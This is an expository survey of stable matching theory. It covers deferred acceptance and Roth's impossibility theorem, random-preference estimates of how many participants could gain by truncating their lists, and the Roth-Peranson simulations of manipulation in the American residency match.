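# Random preference models and how often matching mechanisms can be manipulated

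## Stable matching and when a participant can gain by misreporting

A matching market has two sides, such as medical graduates and hospitals or pupils and schools, and each participant wants a partner from the other side. Many of these markets use a clearinghouse, a central office that collects a ranked list from every participant and computes an assignment from the lists. The rule it uses to compute the assignment is called a matching mechanism. Only the participants know their true preferences, so any of them can submit a false list, and sometimes a false list gets them a better partner. Economists and computer scientists study how often this is possible, and one of their main tools is the random preference model. They draw every participant's preferences at random from a stated distribution, then work out, by proof or by simulation, how many participants could gain by lying.

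The theory behind the counting goes back to a 1962 article, *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, reprinted as Gale and Shapley (2013).

### Stability and deferred acceptance

The applicants are m1, m2, ... and the programs are w1, w2, ..., and each program has one place. (The letters stand for the "men" and "women" of the older papers.) Each participant ranks the acceptable partners on the other side, without ties, and would rather stay unmatched than take anyone left off the list. An applicant and a program block a matching if they prefer each other to what they have. A matching is stable if no pair blocks it and nobody has an unacceptable partner. Stability matters in practice because an applicant in a blocking pair can ask the program for a transfer, the program will agree, and the official assignment will no longer be followed.

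Gale and Shapley proved that every such market has a stable matching by giving a procedure, now called deferred acceptance, that finds one. The applicant-proposing version works as follows.

1. Each applicant proposes to the first program on their list.
2. Each program turns down unacceptable proposers, holds the best of the rest and rejects the others. Holding is not yet accepting.
3. Each rejected applicant proposes to the next program on their list. Each program compares the newcomers with the applicant it holds, keeps the best and rejects the rest.
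4. Step 3 repeats until no rejected applicant has a program left to try. Programs then accept whomever they hold.

In 1984, the economist Alvin Roth found that the clearinghouse for new American doctors had independently arrived at a procedure essentially equivalent to Gale and Shapley's deferred acceptance algorithm (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2012).

*Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) illustrates the steps with a market of three applicants and three programs. Applicant m1 ranks the programs w2, w1, w3, while m2 and m3 both rank them w1, w2, w3. Programs w1 and w3 both rank the applicants m1, m2, m3, while w2 ranks them m3, m1, m2.

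| Round | Proposals | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | m1 to w2; m2 and m3 to w1 | w1 rejects m3 |
| 2 | m3 to w2 | w2 rejects m1 |
| 3 | m1 to w1 | w1 rejects m2 |
| 4 | m2 to w2 | w2 rejects m2 |
| 5 | m2 to w3 | none |

The result pairs m1 with w1, m2 with w3 and m3 with w2. Everything after the first round follows from one rejection. m3 displaces m1, who then displaces m2, who must move to a third choice. This sequence is called a rejection chain, and most of the counting proofs work by following one.

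The procedure must stop because no applicant proposes to the same program twice. With n participants on each side and complete lists, it takes at most n² − 2n + 2 rounds, which is five for n = 3, and the example uses all five. The outcome is stable because if an applicant prefers some program to their match, they already proposed to it and were rejected for someone it preferred. A program only replaces the applicant it holds with one it prefers, so it also prefers its final match to the applicant it rejected.

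### Best for one side, worst for the other

A market can have several stable matchings. Gale and Shapley give an example with three applicants and three programs in which three matchings are stable. In the first, every applicant gets their first choice and every program gets its last. In the second, the reverse holds, and in the third, everyone gets their second choice. A participant's stable partners are those they are matched with in at least one stable matching, so everyone in this example has three.

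When applicants propose, deferred acceptance gives every applicant their best stable partner. The proof shows that no stable partner ever rejects an applicant. Suppose one does, and consider the first such rejection, in which program w rejects m in favour of m′. No stable partner has yet rejected m′, so m′ prefers w to every other program that m′ could get in a stable matching. Since w is a stable partner of m, some stable matching pairs them. In that matching, m′ is unmatched or is matched to a program they like less than w, and w prefers m′ to m. So m′ and w block the matching, which contradicts its stability.

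The same matching gives every program its worst stable partner. Suppose w holds m at the end, and some other stable matching gives w an applicant it likes less. There m is not matched with w, m's best stable partner, so m and w would block that matching.

The order in which applicants propose does not affect the outcome, because every order gives all applicants their best stable partners, and the preference lists alone determine who those are. The same participants also stay unmatched in every stable matching, a result that Roth credits to McVitie and Wilson (1970). The stable matching that is best for applicants is also the worst for programs. It therefore matches every applicant who has a partner in any stable matching, and only those programs that have a partner in all of them. Since every matching contains equal numbers of applicants and programs, the same applicants and programs must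 be matched in every stable matching.

If the programs propose instead, each program gets its best stable partner and each participant on the other side gets their worst. Running the procedure both ways therefore shows whether a participant has more than one stable partner. If they get the same partner both times, that partner is both their best and their worst, so they have no other. In the five-round example above, both versions give the same matching, so nobody has a second stable partner.

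### No stable mechanism is safe for everyone

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no mechanism that always produces a stable matching is strategy-proof for all participants. His original proof used three participants on each side, but two are enough:

| Participant | First choice | Second choice |
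|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1 | w2 |
| m2 | w2 | w1 |
| w1 | m2 | m1 |
| w2 | m1 | m2 |

There are two ways to pair everyone. Pairing m1 with w1 and m2 with w2 gives both applicants their first choice, so neither would join a blocking pair and the matching is stable. Pairing m1 with w2 and m2 with w1 gives both programs their first choice, so it is stable for the same reason. No other matching is stable, because it would leave an applicant and a program unmatched, and those two would form a blocking pair.

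Suppose the applicants propose. Deferred acceptance stops after one round, with program w1 holding m1, its second choice. Suppose instead that w1 submits a list with only m2 on it. It rejects m1, who then proposes to w2. Program w2 prefers m1 to m2, so it rejects m2, who proposes to w1. The procedure ends with w1 holding m2, its first choice. The misreport worked because rejecting m1 started a rejection chain that led a better applicant to propose to w1.

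The theorem follows from the same four lists. Given the true lists, a stable mechanism must pick either the applicants' favourite matching or the programs' favourite. If it picks the applicants' favourite, w1 can gain by listing only m2, because the programs' favourite is then the only stable matching and the mechanism has to choose it. If it picks the programs' favourite, m1 can gain in the same way by listing only w1.

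Under deferred acceptance, only participants on the side that receives proposals can gain by misreporting. Dubins and Freedman (1981), in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm*, and Roth, independently, proved that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every proposer, meaning that no proposer can get a better partner by submitting a false list, whatever the others submit.

Dubins and Freedman's argument uses the fact that the order in which applicants propose does not affect the outcome. Take equal numbers of applicants and programs, with complete lists, and let the applicant who might lie wait until all the others have settled. One program, W, has then had no proposal, and the procedure will end as soon as it gets one. Suppose the applicant would get their fifth choice by being honest. Then their four favourites all reject them before anyone proposes to W. Suppose also that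 they could get their second choice by lying, and that under the lie they propose only to programs they like at least that well. The resulting chain of proposals and rejections must end with a proposal to W. But an honest applicant makes those proposals too, along with others, and extra proposals by one applicant can only add to the proposals and rejections that follow. So if the applicant were honest, W would get its proposal before their fourth favourite rejected them, and the procedure would end before they could reach their fifth choice. Adding less-liked programs to the false list does not help, because any rejection that follows from the shorter list also follows from the longer one.

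The protection is slightly weaker for groups. No coalition of proposers can lie so that every member strictly gains, but a lie can help others without hurting the liar. In the five-round example, if m2 lists only w3, m2 still gets w3, and m1 and m3 both get their first choices.

### The test: more than one stable partner

In a one-to-one market where applicants propose and everyone else reports truthfully, a program can gain by misreporting if and only if it has more than one stable partner.

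We first prove the "only if" direction. Suppose program w has only one stable partner, but can submit a false list that gets it a partner m whom it truly likes better. The resulting matching is stable for the submitted lists, and it stays stable if w moves m to the top of its false list. On these revised lists, deferred acceptance with programs proposing gives w its best stable partner according to its submitted list, which is m. But truth-telling is a dominant strategy for w when programs propose, and it would give w its only stable partner, whom it likes less than m, which is a contradiction. This argument is Dubins and Freedman's, and it shows more generally that under any stable mechanism, no participant can lie to get a partner they like better than their best stable partner. By the same reasoning, a program that is unmatched in every stable matching cannot gain by lying either. Immorlica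 and Mahdian's *Marriage, Honesty, and Stability* gives a shorter version of the proof that skips moving m to the top, but that step matters because deferred acceptance uses the submitted ranking, not the true one.

For the other direction, truncation is enough. Truncation means submitting one's true list cut off early, so as to reject partners one would accept. Suppose w has several stable partners and cuts its list just below the best of them. The programs' best matching is still stable, since w keeps its partner there and a shorter list creates no new blocking pairs. So w has a partner in at least one stable matching for the submitted lists. The same participants are unmatched in all such matchings, so w has a partner in every one, and that partner must be on the shortened list. Since w cannot get anyone it prefers to its best stable partner, it gets that best partner, whereas its true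 list would have given it its worst stable partner.

All this assumes that w knows where to cut. *Optimal Truncation in Matching Markets* (Coles and Shorrer, 2013) illustrates the risk of cutting too much with a market of three on each side, in which w1 ranks m1, m2, m3 and gets m3 by reporting honestly. If w1 cuts off m3, this starts a chain that leads m2 to propose to w1. Cutting off m2 as well starts the same chain, but w1 then rejects m2, receives no other proposal, and ends up unmatched. The test therefore identifies participants who could gain if they knew enough about the other lists, but it does not predict who will try.

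Programs can also truncate their lists together. According to *Coalition Manipulation of Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (2020), Gale and Sotomayor showed in 1985 that if all the receivers truncate their lists in the right places, each gets its best stable partner even though the other side proposes.

The test is useful for counting because it replaces a search over all possible false lists with a property of the true ones. If w's only stable partner is m, then m's only stable partner is w, so participants with a unique stable partner come in pairs. As Immorlica and Mahdian point out, this means that when the two sides are equal in number, the same number of applicants and programs have several stable partners. Game theorists call the set of stable matchings the core, and the size of the core is the share of participants with more than one stable partner. This share can be small even when there are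 many stable matchings. When applicants propose, the size of the core among programs is exactly the share of programs that could gain by misreporting. For other stable mechanisms, it is an upper limit on that share on each side. The equivalence requires one place per program; a program with several places can sometimes gain even when the programs propose.

### School choice

The same mathematics applies to public school systems, but the district usually ranks students for each school by published rules, such as whether a sibling already attends, distance from home or a lottery number. These rankings are called priorities, and they take the place of the school's own preferences. Roth similarly noted in 1982 that, to the extent that colleges rank applicants by grades or exam scores, they have less opportunity to misreport. When rules fix the priorities, only students can misreport, and student-proposing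 deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for them even when schools have many places. No participant can therefore gain by misreporting under that mechanism, however many stable partners people have.

Ruling out manipulation can still leave students with places they would rather trade, however. If the m's in the five-round example are students and the w's are schools, m1 and m3 would both like to swap places, and stability forbids it only because m2 has a higher priority than m3 at w1. Some districts have used mechanisms that students can manipulate, and measuring how often misreporting helps under those mechanisms requires a different test.

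### From possible to frequent

Proving Roth's theorem takes only one market in which someone can gain by misreporting, and four short preference lists are enough to construct it. The theorem does not establish how common such markets are. The examples above cover both extremes, from a market where no one has more than one stable partner to one where everyone has three.

With two applicants and two programs, we can count the cases by hand. Each of the four participants has two possible complete lists, which makes 16 markets. In eight of them, both applicants put the same program first; that program gets its favourite, and there is only one stable matching. In the other eight, the applicants put different programs first, and a second stable matching exists only if each program prefers the applicant who ranks it last, which happens in two of the eight. If all lists are equally likely, a program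 can therefore gain by lying with probability 1/8. A market with thousands of participants is too large to enumerate this way.

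## Complete uniform lists: how they are analysed and why they give many stable partners

The 16 markets just counted are the smallest case of the uniform model. In this model, n applicants and n programs each rank everyone on the other side, and each of the 2n lists is drawn independently, with every ordering equally likely. There are 6⁶ = 46,656 possible markets with three participants on each side, and about 10¹³¹ with ten. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have therefore studied the model by working out how deferred acceptance behaves on random lists. They found that the probability that a participant has a second stable partner, which is 1/8 when n = 2, rises towards 1 as the market grows.

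### Drawing the lists while the algorithm runs

The analysis uses a version of deferred acceptance, due to McVitie and Wilson, in which applicants enter one at a time. Each new applicant proposes, which may start a chain of rejections and further proposals, and the next applicant enters once a proposal reaches an empty program. The order of proposals does not affect the matching, so the result is the same as in the version with rounds.

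The algorithm reads each list one entry at a time, so we do not need to generate the lists in advance. When an applicant proposes, we can pick a program at random from those they have not yet tried. When a program receives its kth proposal, each of the k applicants is equally likely to be its favourite among them, so we can decide at random, with probability 1/k, that it prefers the newcomer to all the others. Knuth, Motwani and Pittel (1990), in *Stable Husbands*, point out that this technique, known as deferred decisions, is equivalent to running the algorithm on complete random lists.

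The programs an applicant can still draw depend on which ones they have already tried, which complicates the analysis. Giving applicants "amnesia" removes this dependence. Each applicant draws from all n programs every time, discarding any program they have already tried and drawing again. The first program they keep is still equally likely to be any of the untried ones, so the lists stay uniform. Every draw is now an independent pick from the same n programs, whichever applicant makes it.

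### The coupon collector

Once a program has received a proposal, it always holds an applicant. The procedure therefore ends when the last of the n programs receives its first proposal, because n programs then hold n applicants. The discarded draws cannot delay this moment. *The Distribution of Envy in Matching Markets* (Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first time a program is drawn, the draw cannot be a repeat, so it always produces a proposal.

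The length of the run is thus the number of random draws it takes to see all n programs at least once. This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a collector who buys packets with a random card in each until the set is complete. If j programs are still empty, a draw reaches one of them with probability j/n, so it takes n/j draws on average to reach one. Adding these averages from j = n down to j = 1 gives an expected total of n(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n), or nH_n.

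For n = 1,000 the total is about 7,485 draws, and the last vacancies take the most draws to fill. The first 500 programs receive a proposal within about 693 draws, whereas the last ten take about 2,929, of which the final one takes 1,000.

L. B. Wilson published this argument in 1972. Since the draws include discarded repeats, the expected number of proposals is at most nH_n. Donald Knuth then lowered this limit to (n − 1)H_n + 1 and showed that the true figure is below nH_n by at most a constant multiple of (log n)⁴, according to the history in Pittel (2017), *On likely solutions of the stable matching problem with unequal numbers*. For two applicants and two programs, Knuth's limit of 2.5 is the exact expected number, because half the time the applicants have different first choices and make two proposals in all, and half the time they have the same first choice and make three.

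### Good ranks for proposers, poor ranks for receivers

An applicant who ends up with their fifth choice has made five proposals. The total number of proposals is therefore the sum of the ranks applicants give their matches, and the average applicant gets a program ranked about H_n. On a list of 1,000, that is between seventh and eighth place. Ortega and colleagues approximate the distribution of ranks by assuming that each proposal is permanently accepted with probability 1/H_n, which would give about 13 percent of applicants in a market of 1,000 their first choice. Pittel (1992), in *On Likely Solutions of a Stable Marriage Problem*, proved that even the worst rank among applicants is only of order (log n)² with high probability.

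Programs receive the same proposals, about H_n each, but they do not choose who makes them. The proposers fall at random places on a program's list, and the program keeps the best. With k proposals, the best has an average rank of (n + 1)/(k + 1), so a program with seven proposals in a market of 1,000 can expect an applicant ranked about 125th. Programs with only one or two proposals do much worse and raise the average rank number. For large markets the average is close to n/ln n, or about 145 when n = 1,000. *Scaling Behavior in the Stable Marriage Problem* notes the oddity that proposers are rejected nearly every time yet finish far better off than the side that rejects them.

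If the programs propose instead, using the same lists, the averages swap, to a rank of about 7.5 for programs and about 145 for applicants. Each program gets its worst stable partner when applicants propose and its best when programs propose, so the typical program must have quite different partners in the two cases.

Averages alone do not show how many programs have only one stable partner, but a short argument does. Such a program gets the same partner whichever side proposes. The argument has two cases, depending on whether that partner is among the top √n applicants on the program's list.

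- Suppose the partner is not. When programs propose, their average rank is at most H_n, so no more than a share H_n/√n of them can expect a partner ranked below √n.
- Suppose the partner is. When applicants propose, they make at most about nH_n proposals, and each comes from the receiving program's top √n with probability about 1/√n. So only about a share H_n/√n of programs can expect to hear from any of these applicants.

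Together, the two cases cover a share of at most about 2H_n/√n. This bound is weak for small markets (47 percent for n = 1,000), but it falls to 3 percent for n = 1,000,000 and approaches zero as n grows.

Pittel, Shepp and Veklerov proved that the expected number of programs with a single stable partner is smaller still, asymptotic to (ln n)², as Pittel reports. That is about 48 programs out of 1,000. The other 95 percent or so have several stable partners, and could therefore gain by truncating their lists when applicants propose.

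### How many partners each participant has

Knuth and colleagues count the stable partners of one chosen program, w. They first run the applicant-proposing procedure, which gives w its worst stable partner. Then w dismisses that applicant, who resumes proposing and sets off a rejection chain. During the chain, w refuses everyone it likes less than the best applicant who has already proposed to it. If someone better proposes, w accepts, and everyone is matched again. The new matching is stable, so the newcomer is w's next stable partner. The program then dismisses the newcomer, and the process repeats until some applicant has been rejected by every program. In effect, w truncates its list a little further each time and sees whom it gets.

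Under deferred decisions, the kth applicant to propose to w is w's favourite so far with probability 1/k, so w accepts about 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m of its m proposers, or roughly ln m. There are only n applicants, so w can accept at most about ln n of them.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because an applicant may run out of programs to propose to before w has received proposals from many applicants. The proof considers the first n^(1+δ) draws, where δ is a constant below 1/2. In these draws, each program almost certainly receives proposals from at least n^δ/(2 log n) different applicants, which is enough for it to accept about δ ln n of them. Few of these acceptances happen before the first stable matching. So, for any constant ε > 0, a given participant has between (1/2 − ε) ln n and (1 + ε) ln n stable partners with high probability.

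Pittel's 1992 article closed the gap between the two limits by showing that a participant's number of stable partners approximately follows a normal distribution, with mean and variance both close to ln n. In a market of 1,000, a typical participant therefore has about seven stable partners, give or take two or three.

### Counting stable matchings

Knuth also asked how many stable matchings a random market has on average, and found a formula. *On constrained matchings, stable under random preferences* (Pittel, 2024) gives a short proof of it. In the proof, each applicant gives every program an independent random score between 0 and 1, and each program does the same for every applicant. Lower scores are better, so sorting them from lowest to highest produces uniform random preference lists.

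Suppose a matching pairs m1 with w1, m2 with w2 and so on. Let x_i be the score that applicant i gives their partner and y_j the score that program j gives its partner. Applicant i and program j, with i ≠ j, block the matching if each gives the other a lower score than they give their own partner. Given the partners' scores, this happens with probability x_i·y_j, independently for each pair, so the probability that the matching is stable is the product of (1 − x_i·y_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j. Averaging this product over all possible partners' scores gives the overall probability that this matching is stable. There are n! matchings, each equally likely to be stable, so multiplying by n! gives the expected number of stable matchings.

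For n = 2, the product has two factors, each averaging 3/4, so a given matching is stable with probability 9/16. There are two matchings, so the average number of stable matchings is 9/8. Counting by hand gives the same average, since 14 of the 16 markets have one stable matching and the other two have two, for a total of 18.

In 1989, Pittel used the formula to prove that the expected number of stable matchings is asymptotic to (n ln n)/e, which is about 2,540 for n = 1,000.

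A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Let a be the sum of the x's and b the sum of the y's. An applicant who gives their partner a score of x_i prefers about n·x_i other programs, so a is roughly the applicants' average rank, and b is roughly the programs'. Then:

1. The expected number of blocking pairs is about ab, so the matching is stable with probability of about e^(−ab).
2. The sum of n random scores has density a^(n−1)/(n−1)! near a, provided a is small enough for every score to stay below 1. The same holds for b.
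3. Multiplying these together with n! gives the density of stable matchings with average ranks a and b. For any given a, nearly all of it lies where ab is close to n. Adding up over b leaves n/a.
4. The largest of n random scores that add up to a is about (a ln n)/n. Since no score exceeds 1, a can be at most about n/ln n. The same limit applies to b, and because ab is close to n, a must be at least about ln n.
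5. Adding up n/a between these two limits gives approximately n ln n.

The factor 1/e comes from two corrections to the first step. The probability e^(−ab) overstates the product of the factors (1 − x_i·y_j), and correcting this divides the result by e². It also includes the n pairs who are partners and cannot block, and leaving them out multiplies the result by e.

The third step also explains what Pittel called the "law of hyperbola". With high probability, in every stable matching of a large random market, the applicants' average rank times the programs' average rank is close to n. When n = 1,000, the applicants' best stable matching has an average rank of about 7 for applicants and 145 for programs, and there is also a compromise stable matching in which both sides average about 32.

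### The average and the typical market

The average number of stable matchings could be large because a few rare markets have very many, even if most markets have few. For example, 1,000 applicants and 1,000 programs could form 500 groups, each a copy of the two-by-two market used to prove Roth's theorem, with everyone ranking their own group first. Each group has two stable matchings and can take either independently of the others, so the whole market has 2⁵⁰⁰. Markets with that many stable matchings would add more than 3,000 to the average even if their total probability were only 10⁻¹⁴⁷. Knuth and colleagues raised this possibility in 1990, when the best known lower bound on the number of stable matchings in a typical market was of order ln n, the number of stable partners one participant has.

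Pittel raised the lower bound that holds with high probability to √(n/log n). For n = 1,000 this is about 12, far below the mean of 2,540. In 2009, Lennon and Pittel calculated the mean of the square of the number of stable matchings. Their result implies a standard deviation of about 43 percent of the mean, which is too small for a few rare markets with very many stable matchings to account for most of the mean. According to Pittel, it follows that the number of stable matchings is of order n log n with probability at least 0.84.

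The following table gives the values of the large-market formulas for three sizes. They are approximations, and least accurate in the first row.

| Participants per side | Average rank, proposing side | Average rank, receiving side | Stable partners per participant | Share with several stable partners | Average number of stable matchings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2 | 22 | 4.6 | 79% | 169 |
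| 1,000 | 7.5 | 145 | 6.9 | 95% | 2,540 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 1,086 | 9.2 | 99% | 33,900 |

The relevant measure for manipulation is the share of participants with several stable partners. The thousands of stable matchings in the second row are different combinations of about seven stable partners per participant.

### When programs must rank everyone

These programs gain by truncating their lists, which some clearinghouses do not allow. Teo, Sethuraman and Tan (2001) asked in *Gale-Shapley Stable Marriage Problem Revisited* what a program can achieve if it must rank every applicant and can only change their order. It can then reject an applicant only when it has another one to hold.

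The following example of such a lie, with five applicants and five programs, is adapted from *Stable Nash Equilibria in the Gale-Shapley Matching Game* (Gupta, Iwama and Miyazaki, 2015). Program w4 holds m4, its second choice. Its first choice, m5, is at w5, which prefers m4. After two rejections, applicant m3 proposes to w4, which ranks m3 last. If w4 is honest, it rejects m3 and keeps m4. But suppose w4 has placed m3 above m4 on its submitted list. It then rejects m4, who proposes to w5 and displaces m5. Applicant m5 then proposes to w4, which accepts its first choice and rejects m3. The lie depends on m3's proposal, without which w4 could have rejected m4 only by truncating its list.

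Teo and colleagues' algorithm finds the best reordering of a program's list without searching all n! lists. It starts with the first applicant who proposes to the program, moves that applicant to the top of the list and runs deferred acceptance again to see who proposes afterwards. It does the same for each new proposer, keeping those it moved up earlier just below. Each applicant moves to the top at most once, so n runs are enough. Gupta and colleagues proved that the algorithm finds every partner the program could get by reordering.

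Teo, Sethuraman and Tan concluded from simulations that a program's chances of gaining from such a lie are "slim". They argued from this that Singapore could assign pupils to secondary schools with a stable mechanism without worrying much about strategic behaviour. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, later measured these chances by computing the best reorderings for uniform random lists. Of 1,000 markets with 20 participants on each side, there were 411 in which no program could gain, 151 in which exactly one could, and one in which ten could. On average, about 1.5 of the 20 programs could gain, or 8 percent.

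That is far fewer than could gain by truncating. The (ln n)² formula, which is only a rough guide for such a small market, implies that about 11 of the 20 programs have several stable partners. The figure is therefore low in large part because short lists are banned. Coles and Shorrer found that when programs may truncate, a program's best truncation in the uniform model removes a share of its list that approaches 100 percent as the market grows.

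An applicant can also help a program by misreporting his own list. Hosseini and colleagues describe a market with four applicants and four programs in which program w1 receives only one proposal, from m2, and so cannot gain by reordering its list. If applicant m1 moves w1 from third place to first on his list, he displaces m2, who displaces m3 from another program. m3 then proposes to w1, which prefers him to both m1 and m2. m1 loses his place at w1 and ends up at the same program as he would have with his true list. In their simulations, misreports of this kind, which leave the applicant no worse off, helped programs more often than the programs' own reorderings did.

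### What the results depend on

The uniform model assumes equal numbers on the two sides and complete lists, and both assumptions keep rejection chains going. When w rejects its partner, every other program already holds someone, so a proposal to any of them leaves one applicant without a place, and that applicant proposes next. The chain can end only when w accepts someone or when an applicant has tried all n programs, which takes a long time, and w keeps receiving proposals in the meantime. A single vacant program would give the chain another place to end, so Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2013), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, call the large core of the equal-sided market a "knife-edge" case. Short lists also end chains, because applicants run out of programs to try.

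The model also assumes that participants' tastes are independent and that no one is more popular than anyone else. Suppose instead that applicants' lists are still uniform but all programs rank the applicants identically. In any stable matching, the top-ranked applicant gets their first choice, the next gets their favourite among the remaining programs, and so on. There is therefore only one stable matching, and nobody can gain by lying. Yet the applicants do about as well as before. The sum of their ranks is (n + 1)H_n − n on average (Knuth 1996, *An exact analysis of stable allocation*), so for n = 1,000 their average rank is 6.5 instead of about 7.5. Applicants can therefore get good ranks even when there is only one stable matching. For participants to have many stable partners, as they do in the uniform model, programs must also disagree about who the best applicants are.

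Real participants often have similar preferences. In *Stable Matchings in Metric Spaces*, Karkeh Abadi and Prabhakar (2017) object that preference lists are rarely random in practice. They cite the American residency match, where applicants largely want the same programs and programs rank applicants similarly. Pittel presents the uniform case as a benchmark for models that might be more realistic.

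## Short lists: the residency match and the Roth-Peranson simulations

When participants rank everyone on the other side in uniformly random order, almost everyone in a large market has several stable partners. But in a real market with thousands of programs, nobody ranks them all. In the 1990s, Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson measured how many people could gain by misreporting their preferences in the residency match, and found only a few dozen among more than 20,000.

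### The residency match

The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns new American doctors to hospital training posts, called residencies. Before it began in the early 1950s, hospitals competed by making offers earlier and earlier, and by the 1940s doctors typically signed contracts two years before starting work. Under the match, applicants interview at programs, and then each side ranks those it has met. In 1996, 24,749 applicants and 3,758 programs submitted lists for about 22,600 positions. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted lists for 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026).

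Until 1997, the match used an algorithm in which the programs did most of the proposing. In the mid-1990s, student groups complained that it favoured hospitals, and medical schools reported that students were discussing how to game it. The NRMP's board commissioned a new algorithm in 1995. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the result, an applicant-proposing procedure that the match first used in March 1998.

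About 4 percent of applicants take part as couples, who rank pairs of jobs, and some second-year positions require a separate first-year position. With links like these, a stable matching may not exist, and even if one does, there may be none that is best for every applicant. Roth and Peranson therefore could not measure manipulation simply by running deferred acceptance once with applicants proposing and once with programs proposing. Instead, they experimented on the lists submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, treating them as true preferences.

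### Cutting every list at once

The direct test would be to change one applicant's list, rerun the match and see whether that applicant does better. Doing this separately for every participant was computationally infeasible, so Roth and Peranson changed all the lists together:

1. Run the match on the submitted lists.
2. Cut each matched applicant's list just above their match. Someone who got their third choice now lists only their first two.
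3. Run the match again. Everyone with a cut list now gets either a better match or none.
4. Restore the full lists of those who did not gain, leave the others cut, and run the match again.
5. Repeat step 4 until everyone whose list is still cut gains.

For 1993, under the old algorithm, the first round cut the lists of 17,209 applicants, and 4,546 of them got a better match. Most of these 4,546 gained only because other applicants had given up their places. When only their lists stayed cut, 2,093 applicants gained, and 1,036 gained in the next round. By the thirteenth round, 22 cut lists remained, and all 22 applicants gained.

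In a market without couples or linked positions, this procedure never drops anyone who could gain alone. When programs propose, an applicant gains from cutting their list if this sets off a chain of rejections that ends in a better offer for them. If other applicants have cut their lists too, they reject more programs, and those programs make more offers, so the applicant still gets the better offer. The final group can also include people who gain only because others in the group have cut their lists, so Roth and Peranson call the final count an upper bound.

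In such a simple market, the final count of applicants would be exact. Suppose that everyone whose list is still cut has a better match than before, and that some applicant and program would block the new matching under the true lists. The applicant prefers that program to a match on their shortened list, so the program must be on the shortened list too. The pair would then also block the new matching under the cut lists, which is impossible because the matching is stable under those lists. So the new matching is stable under the true lists, and each remaining applicant has a better stable partner, whom they could get by truncating their list even if no one else did. Any overcount of applicants must therefore come from couples and linked positions. The argument can also fail for programs, which have several places and may leave one empty after cutting their lists.

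The experiment considers only truncations, which are enough in a simple market because deferred acceptance never uses the part of a list below the final match. To test whether this holds approximately in the residency match, Roth and Peranson took the applicants' lists for 1993, 1994 and 1995 and deleted everything below each applicant's match. Of more than 60,000 applicants, only four got a different result.

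### How many could gain

The experiment produced the following upper bounds. "Old" is the algorithm in which programs did most of the proposing, and "new" is the one in which applicants propose.

| Year | Applicants, old | Applicants, new | Programs, old | Programs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12 | 0 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 13 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 16 | 2 | 23 | 36 |
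| 1996 | 11 | 9 | 14 | 18 |

The highest figures are about 0.1 percent of applicants and 1 percent of programs. As the theory predicts, applicants have more opportunities to manipulate under the old algorithm, and programs have more under the new one. In a simple market, the second column would be all zeros.

The program figures are too high because they include programs that gained only from another program's truncation. For 1995, Roth and Peranson took a random half of the programs in each final group and restarted the experiment with only those programs' lists truncated. A program that had gained only from another's truncation now had about an even chance of losing that benefit. Doubling the new counts to account for the omitted half gave 12 programs instead of 23 under the old algorithm, and 22 instead of 36 under the new one.

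Programs can also misreport how many places they have, for example by holding some back to fill after the match. In a similar experiment, between 8 and 44 programs could get better doctors for their remaining places this way, depending on the year and the algorithm.

As a check, Roth and Peranson repeated the truncation experiment on the separate match for thoracic surgery, which has no couples or linked positions. Applicants submitted 883 lists over five years. Only four applicants could have gained under the old procedure, two in 1992 and two in 1993, and they were the same four who did better when applicants proposed. In the other three years there was only one stable matching.

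Later papers often quote a different number for the main match. Immorlica and Mahdian write that 21 of the 24,749 applicants in 1996 could have affected their match by submitting false preferences. In Roth and Peranson's results, 21 is the number of applicants whose match changed when the new algorithm replaced the old one, with twelve doing better and nine doing worse. In a simple market, all 21 would have done better, and all could have gained by truncating their lists under the old algorithm. In the actual market, the estimate is that at most 11 applicants could gain under the old algorithm and at most 9 under the new one. All of these numbers are below 0.1 percent of applicants, so the mistake does not affect these papers' argument.

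### Artificial markets with short lists

To explain why the numbers were so small, Roth and Peranson simulated markets with n applicants, n programs with one place each, and preference lists drawn uniformly at random. They measured the size of the core by running deferred acceptance twice, once with applicants proposing and once with programs proposing.

With complete lists, the core includes over 90 percent of applicants by n = 1,000, as the (ln n)² formula implies.

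Roth and Peranson then let each applicant rank only k programs, to reflect the limited number of interviews anyone can attend. With k fixed, the core shrinks as the market grows. For k = 10 and n around 100, roughly the size of the thoracic surgery match, about 2 percent of applicants get different matches. For k = 15 and n above 10,000, which is closer to the main match, fewer than 0.1 percent do.

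The difference comes from how rejection chains end. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, estimate that when each applicant lists k programs, about n·e^(−√k) applicants and as many programs stay unmatched. For k = 15 this is 2 percent, or about 200 programs out of 10,000. Suppose program w rejects its partner and starts a chain. Each proposal in the chain is about 200 times as likely to reach a vacant program, which ends the chain, as to reach w. If a proposal reaches w, the newcomer must beat the roughly four applicants (√k on average) who have already proposed there, which happens about one time in five. The probability that w finds a second stable partner is therefore roughly 1/200 × 1/5, or 0.1 percent, close to the simulated figure.

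This calculation is less accurate for small markets. For k = 10 and n = 100 it gives between 5 and 6 percent, well above the simulated 2 percent, partly because it leaves out chains that stop when an applicant reaches the end of their list.

### Were the submitted lists truthful?

The artificial markets also helped answer an objection to the experiment. Roth and Peranson had treated the submitted lists as true, but applicants might already have been manipulating them. If all applicants had cut their lists just below their best stable partner, the submitted lists would have had only one stable matching, and the experiment would have found no applicant who could gain, because they had all gained already.

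A second objection was that the old algorithm let applicants propose in some of its steps, so its result might have been far from the worst stable matching for applicants. In that case, comparing its result with the new algorithm's would miss part of the core.

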